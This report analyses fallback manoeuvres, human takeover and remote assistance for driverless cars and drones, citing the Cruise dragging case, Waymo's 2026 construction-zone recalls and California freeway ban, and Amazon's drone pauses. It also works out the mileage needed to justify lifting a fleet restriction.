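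| Stop in lane | Only the brakes are reliable, or the car may have hit someone | Other vehicles may run into it, and it can block ambulances or strand its passengers |

Stopping in lane is the easiest response to program and verify, but the lane can be the most dangerous place to stop. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 135 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 100 metres away, and the driver brakes but doesn't swerve, they hit it at almost 19 m/s (42 mph). A lane stop is much less dangerous on a quiet street with a 25 mph limit.

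The operator should record where each minimal risk manoeuvre ended and how long the car stayed there. Suppose 60 of 100 manoeuvres end in a live lane, and reviewers find that in 25 of those the car could safely have reached a shoulder or side street. Those 25 count as poor fallback decisions, even if nobody ran into any of the cars.

### The Cruise pull-over of October 2023

Pulling over can be far more dangerous than staying stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and came to a stop. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

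Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. The car was designed to move out of traffic after such a collision. The woman's legs were visible to one of its cameras throughout, but the software did not keep track of her. The car finally stopped because the software misclassified unexpected wheel motion as a mechanical fault.

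The car was already in a minimal risk condition after its first stop. It then left that condition to pull over, based on a wrong assumption about what it had hit. A better rule would keep the car stopped after any impact that might involve a person until a human has checked the camera footage. Cruise made a similar change in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to make them stay stopped after more kinds of collision.

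A Waymo car responded differently when it hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The NTSB reports that the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked, and stopped in its lane almost immediately after the impact. The child walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Making sure that nobody was under the car was worth blocking the lane for a few minutes.

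Events like the Cruise dragging are too rare to predict by counting earlier ones. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a similar event with a risk of serious injury might occur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. But the underlying error, misjudging an impact, can also occur in harmless bumps. Suppose a fleet has 400 minor contacts in a year, and reviewers find that the software got the point of impact wrong in 20 of them. That 5% error rate would be reason enough to stop letting cars move off after a collision on the software's judgement alone.

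The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying in part that the company had not told it about the dragging. Cruise disputed this at first, but its own lawyers later found that staff had failed to point out the pull-over in meetings with regulators.

### Contingencies in the air

A drone has more choices than a car, but each of them uses energy or depends on what is below.

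| Response | When it suits | Hazard it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position or circle | Brief loss of the radio link, or a busy landing pad | Uses up the energy needed to go elsewhere |
| Return to base | Lost link with plenty of battery | The route may cross new traffic or newly closed airspace |
| Divert to another site | Too little energy to return | Another aircraft, or people, may be on the site |
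| Land at once | Failing motor or battery | The drone may come down on a road, on water or among people |
| Parachute | Loss of control | Nobody can steer the drone as it falls |

A parachute greatly reduces the force of a drone's impact but makes the landing point harder to predict. If a 5 kg drone falls from 60 metres without one, and air resistance is ignored, it hits the ground at 34 m/s with about 2,900 joules of energy. Under a parachute that slows it to 5 m/s, it lands with about 63 joules. But the descent takes 12 seconds, and in an 8 m/s wind the drone drifts 96 metres. If an operator flies a drone along a river to avoid people, the parachute may carry it into a nearby street. A parachute also needs height to open, so it may not help in the last seconds before landing.

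The backup plan should change during the flight, because at some point the drone can no longer return to base. The monitor has to compare the remaining battery with the energy each option needs in the current wind, and remove any option that is out of reach. A drone with only one option left is already in trouble, even if it is still flying its planned route. The number of minutes drones spend in this state per 1,000 flight hours is a useful measure of margin.

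### Lost link

A drone that loses its radio link usually waits a set time for the link to come back, then starts its preloaded plan. A longer wait means fewer needless returns, but the drone flies further with nobody able to command it. Suppose a fleet has 200 dropouts in 1,000 flight hours, of which 30 last more than 3 seconds and 6 last more than 10. A 3-second limit would trigger the plan 30 times and a 10-second limit only 6 times, but at 20 m/s a drone covers 200 metres in 10 seconds.

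The operator should log the location and duration of every link dropout, including those too short to trigger the lost-link plan. If dropouts on one route lengthen from 1 second to 2.5 seconds over several weeks, perhaps because a new building blocks the signal, the count of lost-link contingencies will still be zero.

Several drones can lose contact with the same radio mast at once and then queue for the same landing pad. Preloaded plans that are safe for one drone may therefore be unsafe for the fleet, so the operator should assign the drones different holding points or landing sites.

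A lost-link plan also assumes that the aircraft can still carry it out. In April 2006 a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B drone crashed outside Nogales, Arizona. The pilot's console had locked up, so he moved control to the one beside it, which a colleague was using to operate the camera. When that console took over flying the aircraft, a lever that had adjusted the camera began controlling the engine, and its position cut off the fuel. The NTSB found that the pilot had not followed the checklist for matching the levers before switching.

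The drone began to descend, and the pilot did not know why. He cut the radio link on purpose so that the drone would follow its lost-link plan and climb, but it could not climb because the faulty handover had left it without engine power. Nobody was hurt, but the case shows how a failed handover can also disable the automatic fallback.

### The driver in the seat

A car with a driver's seat can prompt the person sitting there to take over. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. As soon as the car issues this prompt, called a transition demand, it must suspend anything unrelated to driving on its built-in screens. If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimal risk manoeuvre.

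As first adopted in 2020, the regulation required the car to wait at least 10 seconds after the demand began before starting that manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. Countries have amended it several times since, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a fourth supplement to the 01 series as adopted, so manufacturers should check the figure in the version that applies to them.

At 130 km/h a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds. Ten seconds is enough warning for a motorway exit, which the car knows about in advance, but not for a load that falls from a lorry 100 metres ahead, which the car would reach in under 3 seconds. The system has to handle such an emergency itself. The regulation treats a collision as imminent when braking below 5 m/s² can no longer avoid it.

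Most drivers take over well within 10 seconds. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, depending on how urgent the situation was, what the driver was doing and how the car gave its warning. Many of the experiments staged an emergency in a simulator, and people who know they are in an experiment may be more alert than someone an hour into a commute.

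Drivers without time pressure take longer and vary more. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 people in a motorway simulator and let them take over when they felt ready. Their times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, with a median of about 4.5 seconds when they were watching the road and about 6 when they were reading. A sample of 26 is too small to show how long the slowest 1% of drivers would take, which manufacturers need to know. If a fleet issues 10,000 transition demands a month and drivers miss the time limit on 2% of them, its vehicles will perform 200 minimal risk manoeuvres a month on fast roads.

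Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic. In another 2017 experiment, Zhenji Lu and colleagues showed 34 people short animated clips of a three-lane road and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their accuracy in placing the other cars stopped improving once the clips lasted 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speeds were still improving at 20 seconds. A driver who takes the wheel after 3 seconds may therefore change lanes without realising how quickly the car behind is approaching.

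Response time is a poor indicator by itself. Suppose 990 of 1,000 drivers take over within 10 seconds, but 40 of them then brake hard or drift out of their lane in the next 15 seconds. The success rate is 99% based on response time alone, but 95% when the driving afterward is included. The operator should check the driving for at least 20 seconds after each handover.

The Uber crash in Tempe shows that a late warning is of little use. The NTSB found that the car sounded its first alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is too late for even a fully attentive person to respond. The safety driver would have needed to see the danger herself, but the NTSB found that she had been looking at her phone, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

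### Remote drivers

A remote driver has the same problems as a driver in the seat, plus a communication delay, because video takes time to arrive and steering and braking commands take time to return. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 250 milliseconds for its overseas assistants. If that delay applied in both directions, a remote driver would lose half a second to communication alone.

| Speed | Stopping distance with the car's own backup | Stopping distance with the remote driver |
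|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (11 mph) | 5 m | 10 m |
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 15 m | 25 m |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 50 m | 70 m |

These distances assume braking at 5 m/s², after a delay of 0.5 seconds if the car brakes itself, or 1 second plus the link delay if the remote driver brakes. Remote driving therefore seems best suited to moving a stranded car at low speed. The median link delay also does not show the worst periods. If the delay rises to 1 second each way for 1% of the time, the remote driver needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s during those periods, and may not notice the change until the car responds late.

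A remote driver cannot take over when the link to the car fails, so the car must be able to stop safely on its own. The operator should track how many times per hour of remote driving the link's delay exceeds a set limit, and lower the permitted speed when that rate rises.

### Remote assistants and the Austin school bus

Delay matters less for remote assistance, because the car usually waits for the answer. The bigger risk is a wrong answer. The NTSB's preliminary report on the school-bus incident of 12 January 2026 in Austin gives the clearest public example. The weather was clear, the road was dry, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car approaching from the opposite direction stopped and sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

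The NTSB has established that sequence but not the probable cause. Its preliminary report does not explain why the assistant got the answer wrong or describe the video on the assistant's screen. The wording of the question may have contributed, because "no" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The four vehicles that had already driven past might also have made it look as if the bus was not loading.

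This failure differed from the software fault that led to the school-bus recall. The car stopped and requested help when it was uncertain, as a cautious system should, but the human's wrong answer undid that precaution. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA, in its recall query, will look for the causes of the incidents that followed the remedy, which could show how many of them involved a wrong answer from a human.

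An operator can make one wrong answer less dangerous by requiring two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. Both assistants see the same video, so something that would mislead anyone, such as glare on the camera, can make them both wrong. If each is wrong once in 500 answers and a fifth of those mistakes have such a shared cause, both will be wrong about once in 2,500, compared with once in 250,000 if their mistakes were independent. This is still a fivefold improvement over using one assistant, but the car waits slightly longer and the assistants have more work.

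The answers also need different treatment because a wrong "no" can send a car past children, whereas a wrong "yes" keeps it waiting behind a parked bus. It would be sensible to hold the car on one assistant's "yes", but to release it on a "no" only if its own cameras no longer detect anything resembling flashing lights.

### One pilot and several aircraft

A pilot who supervises several drones relies on them needing help at different times. If each drone needs one minute of attention every half hour, at random, a pilot with 10 drones is busy for a third of the time. But when one drone needs attention, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the other nine does too. With 20 drones, the chance is 47%.

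This calculation is optimistic, because a gust front or a failed radio mast can affect all the drones at once. The pilot also needs time to understand each situation before acting, and has probably not been watching the drone that needs help. The safe number of drones per pilot therefore depends mainly on how long each drone can operate safely without help. A second request can wait if every drone can hold for 5 minutes without using its reserve, but a pilot who is busy with one drone cannot be the fallback for another that needs a decision within 10 seconds.

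The operator can measure this by recording, for each request, how long the drone could safely have waited and how long it actually waited. A 40-second wait is fine if the drone had 5 minutes but a failure if it had only 30 seconds. The operator should assign fewer drones to each pilot when the gap between the two times shrinks, even if no drone has yet run out of time.

### Signs that handover is failing

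Three indicators apply to drivers, pilots and remote assistants alike.

| Indicator | How to count it | What a rise may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missed responses | Requests still unanswered when the vehicle had to act, per 1,000 requests | The vehicle asks too late, people are distracted, or there are too few of them |
| Repeated requests at one place | Requests per 1,000 passes through a junction or along a stretch of route | The map is wrong, the layout has changed or the radio signal is weak |
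| Advice later judged wrong | Wrong answers per 1,000 reviewed, for each type of question | The question is unclear, the video is poor, or assistants are hurried or badly trained |

Repeated requests are the easiest to act on. Suppose one junction produces 60 requests a week when similar junctions produce 4. If 1 answer in 500 is wrong, assistants will give about six wrong answers a year there. Correcting the map would prevent nearly all of them and improve safety more than retraining the assistants would.

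Wrong advice is harder to find, because most of it does no harm and nobody complains. If 2 in every 1,000 answers are wrong, a random sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing no wrong answers. The operator should review a larger share of the questions where a wrong answer could be dangerous, such as those about school buses, emergency scenes and people near the car. Reviewers should answer each question from the same video without seeing the assistant's answer, which might sway them. They should also watch what happened next, because some answers that looked right on the video will prove wrong.

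The operator can get results faster by adding recorded scenes with known answers to a training queue that looks like the real one. If assistants misjudge 3 of 200 recorded school-bus scenes, the operator has found the weakness without any car having to pass a bus. The operator should keep these tests separate from live requests so that they don't delay any cars. It should also compare accuracy with response time, because assistants will probably make more mistakes if their managers reward them for answering quickly.

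## Restricting a fleet and lifting the restriction

A software fault can affect every car in a fleet, so the operator may have to restrict all of them, for example by keeping them off freeways or out of heavy rain. The operator can impose such a limit in minutes. Deciding when to lift it is harder, because a fleet that stays off freeways produces no evidence of how it would drive on them.

### From the signal to the order

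The first sign of trouble may come from the operator's own monitoring, a passenger or a police officer, so outsiders need a quick way to reach the duty manager. On 6 November 2026, several California Highway Patrol officers had to use their cruisers to hold back a driverless Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The patrol said it had no communication with the company about the incident, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

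The duty manager can restrict the fleet at once and leave the review to a committee the next day. At Waymo, the Field Safety Committee reviews events and can limit where the cars drive. The Safety Board, which decides on recalls, is slower. It decided on a recall 4 days after Waymo's first flood limits, 20 days after the committee's freeway halt of May 2026 and 33 days after the committee ordered the school-bus fix. A slow recall decision does little harm if an adequate limit is already in place. Lifting a limit should require more people than imposing one, including someone who did not work on the fix.

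Cars already on a freeway when the order is issued should take the next exit, because stopping immediately would leave them stationary in fast traffic. Remote assistants need to know about the limit so that they do not direct a car back onto the freeway. If the limit depends on outside information, such as a list of planned lane closures, the operator also has to tell the highway agency, which can then report changes to the list.

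On the day a restriction begins, the operator should write down the conditions for lifting it. Otherwise, managers will decide weeks later, when the lost trips are easy to count and the original danger seems less urgent.

### Narrow limits and full stops

Operators and regulators can limit a fleet in several ways:

| What they limit | Example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Amazon stopped drone deliveries near Phoenix after a crash in 2025 | The same fault exists elsewhere |
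| Road type | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways | The fault also appears on city streets |
| Weather | Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when flooding was likely | The road floods before the forecast changes |
| Hours | Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times | Buses also run at other times |
| Fleet size | California asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August 2023 | Every remaining car still has the fault |
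| Software release | An operator returns to the previous release | The previous release has the same fault |

Reducing the number of vehicles is a better response to an overloaded remote-operations centre than to a software fault. Limiting operating hours can be suitable when a danger occurs at predictable times. In November 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped, or planned to stop, driving at the times requested by the Austin school district.

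A narrow limit can remove most of the danger while leaving most of the service running. Suppose a fleet drives 500,000 freeway miles a week and enters a closed construction zone once every 200,000 miles, or 2.5 times a week. If 88% of the entries happen at night, when the fleet drives only 15% of its freeway miles, a night ban prevents 2.2 entries a week. A full freeway ban would also prevent the other 0.3 but would cancel almost seven times as many miles.

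The operator has to know the 88%, which is difficult with so few entries. After six entries, all at night, the true share of daytime entries could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). The evidence is weaker if five of the six cars made the same mistake at the same place. A limit is too narrow if engineers can't explain why the fault would stay within it. It is usually safer to start with a wide limit and narrow it once they know the cause.

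### Phoenix, April 2026

The best-documented recent fleet restriction that had to be widened twice is Waymo's, which concerned freeway construction zones. Waymo describes the first part of the case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). One of its cars on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into planned construction zones.

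The Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April. It limited freeway driving until Waymo had introduced "operational mitigations", including better awareness of closures and responses to them. Waymo does not give the extent of the limits or the date they ended. By 18 May its cars were driving on Bay Area freeways, so the limits had either ended or never applied there.

The first entry met the test for acting on a single event, because a car driving at speed among road workers could kill someone and other cars with the same software could easily miss the same signs. Nine days passed between that entry and the committee's first meeting, during which five more cars entered closed zones. It is unclear when Waymo learned of the first entry, so the delay may have been in detecting it rather than in deciding what to do.

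In all six events, the car had missed a sign at the entrance to a planned closure, and the mitigations covered only that way into a construction zone. A list of planned closures can prevent such entries, but it is much less useful when a crew closes a lane early, moves its cones or starts work without notice. The cars could also enter from the next lane, as they did a month later.

### The freeway halt in May and the return in June

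On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones separating an open lane from lanes under construction. Waymo concluded that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software also ranked two rules in the wrong order. If the planner logged conflicts between avoiding a hazard and staying out of a closed lane, a rise in those conflicts might have revealed the problem before any car crossed the cones.

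CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that a passenger, Elliot Slade, said his Waymo sped up in a construction zone in May while police chased it. This is only one person's account, but it fits Waymo's admission that its cars might "drive at speed" in these zones, and it suggests that entering one could be dangerous.

The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had identified and addressed the root causes. This response fitted the evidence much better than the one in April. Seven cars had entered on one day, by a different route from the Phoenix cars, so nobody could yet say which freeways were safe.

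The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo submitted its report on 12 June, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall (NHTSA, 2026). The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems capable of driverless freeway driving. Waymo began updating them on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June. It may have sent only updated cars onto freeways between 25 and 29 June, but the filing does not specify this.

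The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they detected a possible zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned zones and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. These changes addressed both ways a car could enter a zone. Slowing down also reduced the harm if a car still entered by mistake, since a car at 25 mph is far less dangerous to a worker than one at 65 mph.

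The published record contains no test results or maximum acceptable rate of entries to support the date of 25 June. Engineers can meet the condition "root causes identified and addressed" by finishing their work, whether or not the work succeeds. A better condition would have required the new software to pass a set number of closures without an entry.

Waymo reopened the service in stages. Passenger rides on freeways resumed on 29 July, more than a month after freeway operations began to resume. Phoenix came first, and Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area were to follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. If employees and test riders used the freeways in the meantime, Waymo had time to collect evidence before carrying the public, but it has not published any.

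### Eleven more entries

According to Rivers, Waymo's second recall over closed lanes (26E086) describes eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them.

The California DMV gives different dates. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that, according to the DMV's spokesman, three Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November and the encounter with the Highway Patrol happened the next day. The simplest way to reconcile the accounts is to assume that the three cars of 5 November are among Waymo's first eight incidents and three other cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. But Freedom Bunker reports that the DMV called the Burlingame entries the latest in a series. If so, either the DMV did not know about the 9 November entries when it wrote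 its order, or one of the two accounts gives the wrong date for the same three cars.

The break in Waymo's count at 6 November suggests that the company introduced a new freeway limit that day. If it did, and the dates are right, three cars entered closed lanes within three days of the new limit. In that case the limit, like the April mitigations, did not cover every situation in which the fault could occur.

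The first entry in October should probably have been enough to halt freeway driving. Waymo had already recalled its cars for this fault and told NHTSA that every car had the remedy. One entry would not prove the remedy useless, but Waymo knew that the harm could be severe and that several cars could make the same mistake on one day. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), but there were eleven in 40 days, which is hard to describe that way.

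These counts cannot show how much the June update helped. The spring filing lists 13 entries in 38 days, nearly the same pace as in the autumn, but the fleet may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company expanded its service area in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August. If its weekly freeway mileage had tripled, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 73%. Waymo has the mileage figures, and publishing them would show whether the remedy failed or worked only in part.

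The encounter on Interstate 280 may involve a different gap. The June update improved how a car responds to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Police running a traffic break slow all the lanes by driving across them, often without cones. Freedom Bunker reports that the officers were holding traffic back while a crew cleared debris, but AFP (2026) describes them driving behind a slow construction truck. In either case, the car may not have detected a construction zone, and then the improvement would not have applied.

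### California's freeway ban

The California DMV adopted rules on 28 April that allow targeted limits, such as its freeway ban of 11 November. In August 2023, the department had to ask Cruise to agree to a smaller fleet. Two months later, it suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether.

The ban's scope matched the fault. It covered freeways throughout the state because cars in Los Angeles run similar software, although the incidents the department cited were all in the Bay Area. It did not cover city streets. Waymo halted freeway rides the same day in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the department has no authority. That was sensible, since the risk in construction zones does not depend on the department's jurisdiction.

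The order limits Waymo's permits for public service and for driverless testing. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes a ban on testing without specifying driverless testing, but the order appears to allow tests with a human at the wheel. Waymo told Kelety that it was continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, but did not say where. Supervised tests are the main way to collect new evidence on real roads while a ban is in force.

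If a company's answers after an incident or a police notice of noncompliance describe a fault confined to one situation, the department can restrict operation in that situation without changing the rest of the permit. Repeated entries into zones with workers on foot seem to meet the department's test for an imminent hazard even if no one has been injured, because the test concerns the likelihood of severe harm.

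The ban has no end date. The department will lift it when Waymo demonstrates "effective corrective actions". According to Potter, the company must show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has not published a numerical threshold for reliability. Without one, officials can weigh different kinds of evidence, but Waymo cannot plan a test to meet the standard, and outsiders cannot check whether the company met it.

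### Recalls, authorisations and groundings

NHTSA's main tool is the recall, which works differently from a permit. Once a company decides that its equipment has a safety defect, it must report the defect within five working days. Waymo took four working days in June. NHTSA can order a recall if a company refuses to conduct one, but it doesn't approve each software fix before the cars go back into service.

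In the 17 June version of its filing on construction zones, Waymo promised NHTSA an update "once a remedy is deployed" and described the fix in two general lines. It supplied the details on 2 July, a week after its cars had begun to return to freeways. The federal record is valuable for reconstructing a case afterwards, but it did not control the cars' return.

A restriction can serve as a temporary remedy. Waymo's weather limits were the temporary remedy in the flood recall, though NHTSA (2026) still required an amended report describing the final fix. In the November recall over closed lanes, Waymo is likewise keeping its cars off freeways while it develops a remedy. That recall covers fifth- and sixth-generation systems, whereas the June recall covered only the fifth generation.

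Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives one government the powers that the United States divides between the federal government and the states. Ministers will be able to vary, suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, so they could ban an automated car from motorways and leave it in service elsewhere. They will also be able to fine a company or order it to correct a problem. Since the government will also be responsible for monitoring, the officials who lift a restriction could have the data to judge whether the restriction worked. The full system is not yet in force, so this is untested.

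Aviation regulators often state exactly what will end a grounding. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a crewed Boeing 737-9 in flight, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of that type. Eighteen days later it approved an inspection procedure, and each aircraft could fly again once it passed the inspection. Inspecting each aircraft works well for a hardware fault, which a mechanic can find in one aircraft and rule out in another. It works less well for software, because every copy is the same and the inspector has to judge how it will behave in situations that have not yet occurred.

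### A drone-delivery pause

Amazon stopped its drone deliveries in College Station, Texas, and Tolleson, Arizona, in January 2025 after finding that dust in the air could make the altitude sensor on its MK30 drones misread their height above the ground. The company said this had not caused a safety problem on any delivery. It changed the software and resumed flights about two months later, after the FAA approved the changes.

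Two MK30s had crashed in light rain at a test site in Oregon the previous month, after faulty readings from their lidar sensors. Amazon said the crashes were not the main reason for the pause, but it did act on a possible fault before any drone had fallen on a customer's street.

Grounding the whole fleet was reasonable because every delivery depends on height measurements, and an operator can hardly forecast dust over a particular garden. It also caused the public little inconvenience, since vans could deliver the same parcels. The FAA approved the return to service, an outside check that Waymo's return to freeways in June lacked.

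A second pause, in October 2025, was shorter and covered a smaller area. Amazon stopped deliveries around Tolleson after two of its drones hit the same crane, one after the other. It resumed within days, after its own review found no fault in the drones, and added inspections for moving obstacles such as cranes. Restricting only that area makes sense if the problem is local, but if the drones cannot reliably detect a crane, every delivery area with a building site has the same danger. The second collision also shows why the duty manager needs the power to stop flights without anyone else's approval, because the loss of the first drone was a reason to stop the next one.

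### How many miles would justify a return

Suppose a fleet entered closed zones once every 200,000 freeway miles before its restriction, and the regulator wants a 90% cut in that rate. The new rate must be no more than one entry in 2 million miles. By the rule of three, the fleet needs 6 million miles (3 times 2 million) without an entry to show this at 95% confidence. At 500,000 miles a week, that takes 12 weeks.

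| Cut to show at 95% confidence | Miles needed with no entries | Weeks | Miles needed with one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no worse than before) | 600,000 | 1.2 | 950,000 |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 2.4 | 1.9 million |
| 75% | 2.4 million | 4.8 | 3.8 million |
| 90% | 6 million | 12 | 9.5 million |
| 99% | 60 million | 120 | 95 million |

A fix must cut the rate by well over 90% to have a good chance of passing the 90% test. If it cuts the rate by exactly 90%, the fleet should expect three entries in 6 million miles and has only a 5% chance of having none. The chance of having none rises to 55% with a 98% cut and 74% with a 99% cut. A regulator that accepts 80% confidence needs only 3.2 million miles without an entry, which takes a little over 6 weeks, but it will more often approve a fix that cuts the rate by less than 90%.

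The operator has to set the length of the test in advance. If it restarts the count after every entry without changing the software, a weak fix will eventually pass by luck. If it changes the software, it should restart the count unless it can show that the change has no effect on how the cars handle closed lanes.

Another problem with this calculation is that the fleet cannot collect driverless freeway miles while it is banned from freeways. Allowing it to collect them would expose workers to the fault under test. At the old rate, 6 million miles would produce 30 entries.

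### Evidence without a full fleet

Supervised cars can drive the miles, but this is expensive. A test driver who averages 50 mph for 40 hours a week covers 2,000 miles, so 500,000 miles a week would take 250 drivers.

Counting construction zones is more efficient. If a car passes one every 400 freeway miles, the old rate of one entry in 200,000 miles equals one in 500 zones, and 6 million miles contain 15,000 zones. Fifty test cars that each pass 20 zones a night would reach that total in 15 nights. But if all 50 pass the same 20 zones, they repeatedly test only a few layouts of cones, signs and lorries. The seven entries of 18 May suggest that one layout can mislead many cars. The test should therefore cover many different zones, including short-notice closures and ones where police are directing traffic.

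Test drivers will usually take over before a car crosses the cones, so the number of entries into the closed lane will be close to zero whatever the software does. The operator should instead count each time the planner selected a path into that lane. Some of those paths would have changed before the car reached the cones, so this count overstates the danger, but it does not depend on how soon the driver intervened.

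Simulation is most useful for checking the fix against known failures. The operator can replay the 24 recorded entries from spring and autumn, first with the software each car was running at the time. If the old software enters the closed lane in only 18 of those replays, the simulator fails to reproduce a quarter of the failures, and a perfect score for the new software is weaker evidence that the fix works. Engineers should also keep some recordings out of development, since they may have tuned the new software until it passed the rest.

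A regulator can give the simulations and closed-track tests limited weight. It might count them as 2 million clean miles, which would leave 4 million to drive, or 8 weeks at full mileage. The 2 million is a judgement, so the regulator should publish the figure and the reasons for it. It should also limit how many road miles this evidence can replace, because otherwise a company could replace all of them with a simulation it wrote itself.

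A staged return limits the harm if the evidence is wrong, because the operator exposes more people to a possible remaining fault only as it gathers more evidence against one. The fleet could begin with test drivers until it has shown that it is no worse than before, then run driverless in one city by day until it has shown a 75% cut, and return to night driving and other cities last. Daytime miles provide little evidence about night closures, so the operator should set separate targets for day and night. If a car entered a closure during a driverless stage, the operator would put test drivers back in the cars until engineers understood why.

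### When the restriction itself costs lives

If a fleet crashes less often than human drivers, keeping it off the freeway may cause injuries, because some of its passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling.

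The number of extra crashes caused by moving these miles to human drivers depends on rates that nobody has published for freeways. Suppose that, outside construction zones, human drivers have 1 injury crash per million freeway miles and the robotaxis have 0.3. Moving 500,000 miles a week to human drivers for 12 weeks would then cause about 4 extra injury crashes. Over the same period, an unrepaired fleet left on the freeways would enter 30 closed zones. If hitting a worker at freeway speed is as bad as 20 ordinary injury crashes, the ban prevents more harm than it causes when more than about 1 in 140 of those entries would hit someone.

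The real figure could lie on either side of that line. Eleven entries without a collision are compatible with any chance of a collision up to about 24% per entry. These are far too few events for the lack of injuries to prove that the ban was excessive, or for anyone to be certain that it saved lives.

A plausible fix also changes the balance. If the new software cuts entries by 90%, the ban is worthwhile only if more than 1 entry in 14 would hit a worker. Waiting for proof of a 90% cut at 95% confidence could keep a safer fleet off the road for weeks. This is a good argument for a staged return, with supervised tests starting at once and the most dangerous hours staying closed longest. It is a weaker argument against the original ban, which the department imposed when cars were still entering closed lanes after an earlier supposed fix.

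Waymo's crash reductions may not apply to freeways. It opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the miles behind its figures come from city streets, where crashes differ in speed and kind. Under the ban, some passengers will take a robotaxi by a longer route on city streets instead of switching to a human driver, which may raise or lower their risk. The fault also endangers road workers, who are not passengers. If Waymo published its freeway miles and crashes separately, the DMV could replace the invented rates in this calculation with real ones before deciding how long to keep the cars off the freeway.
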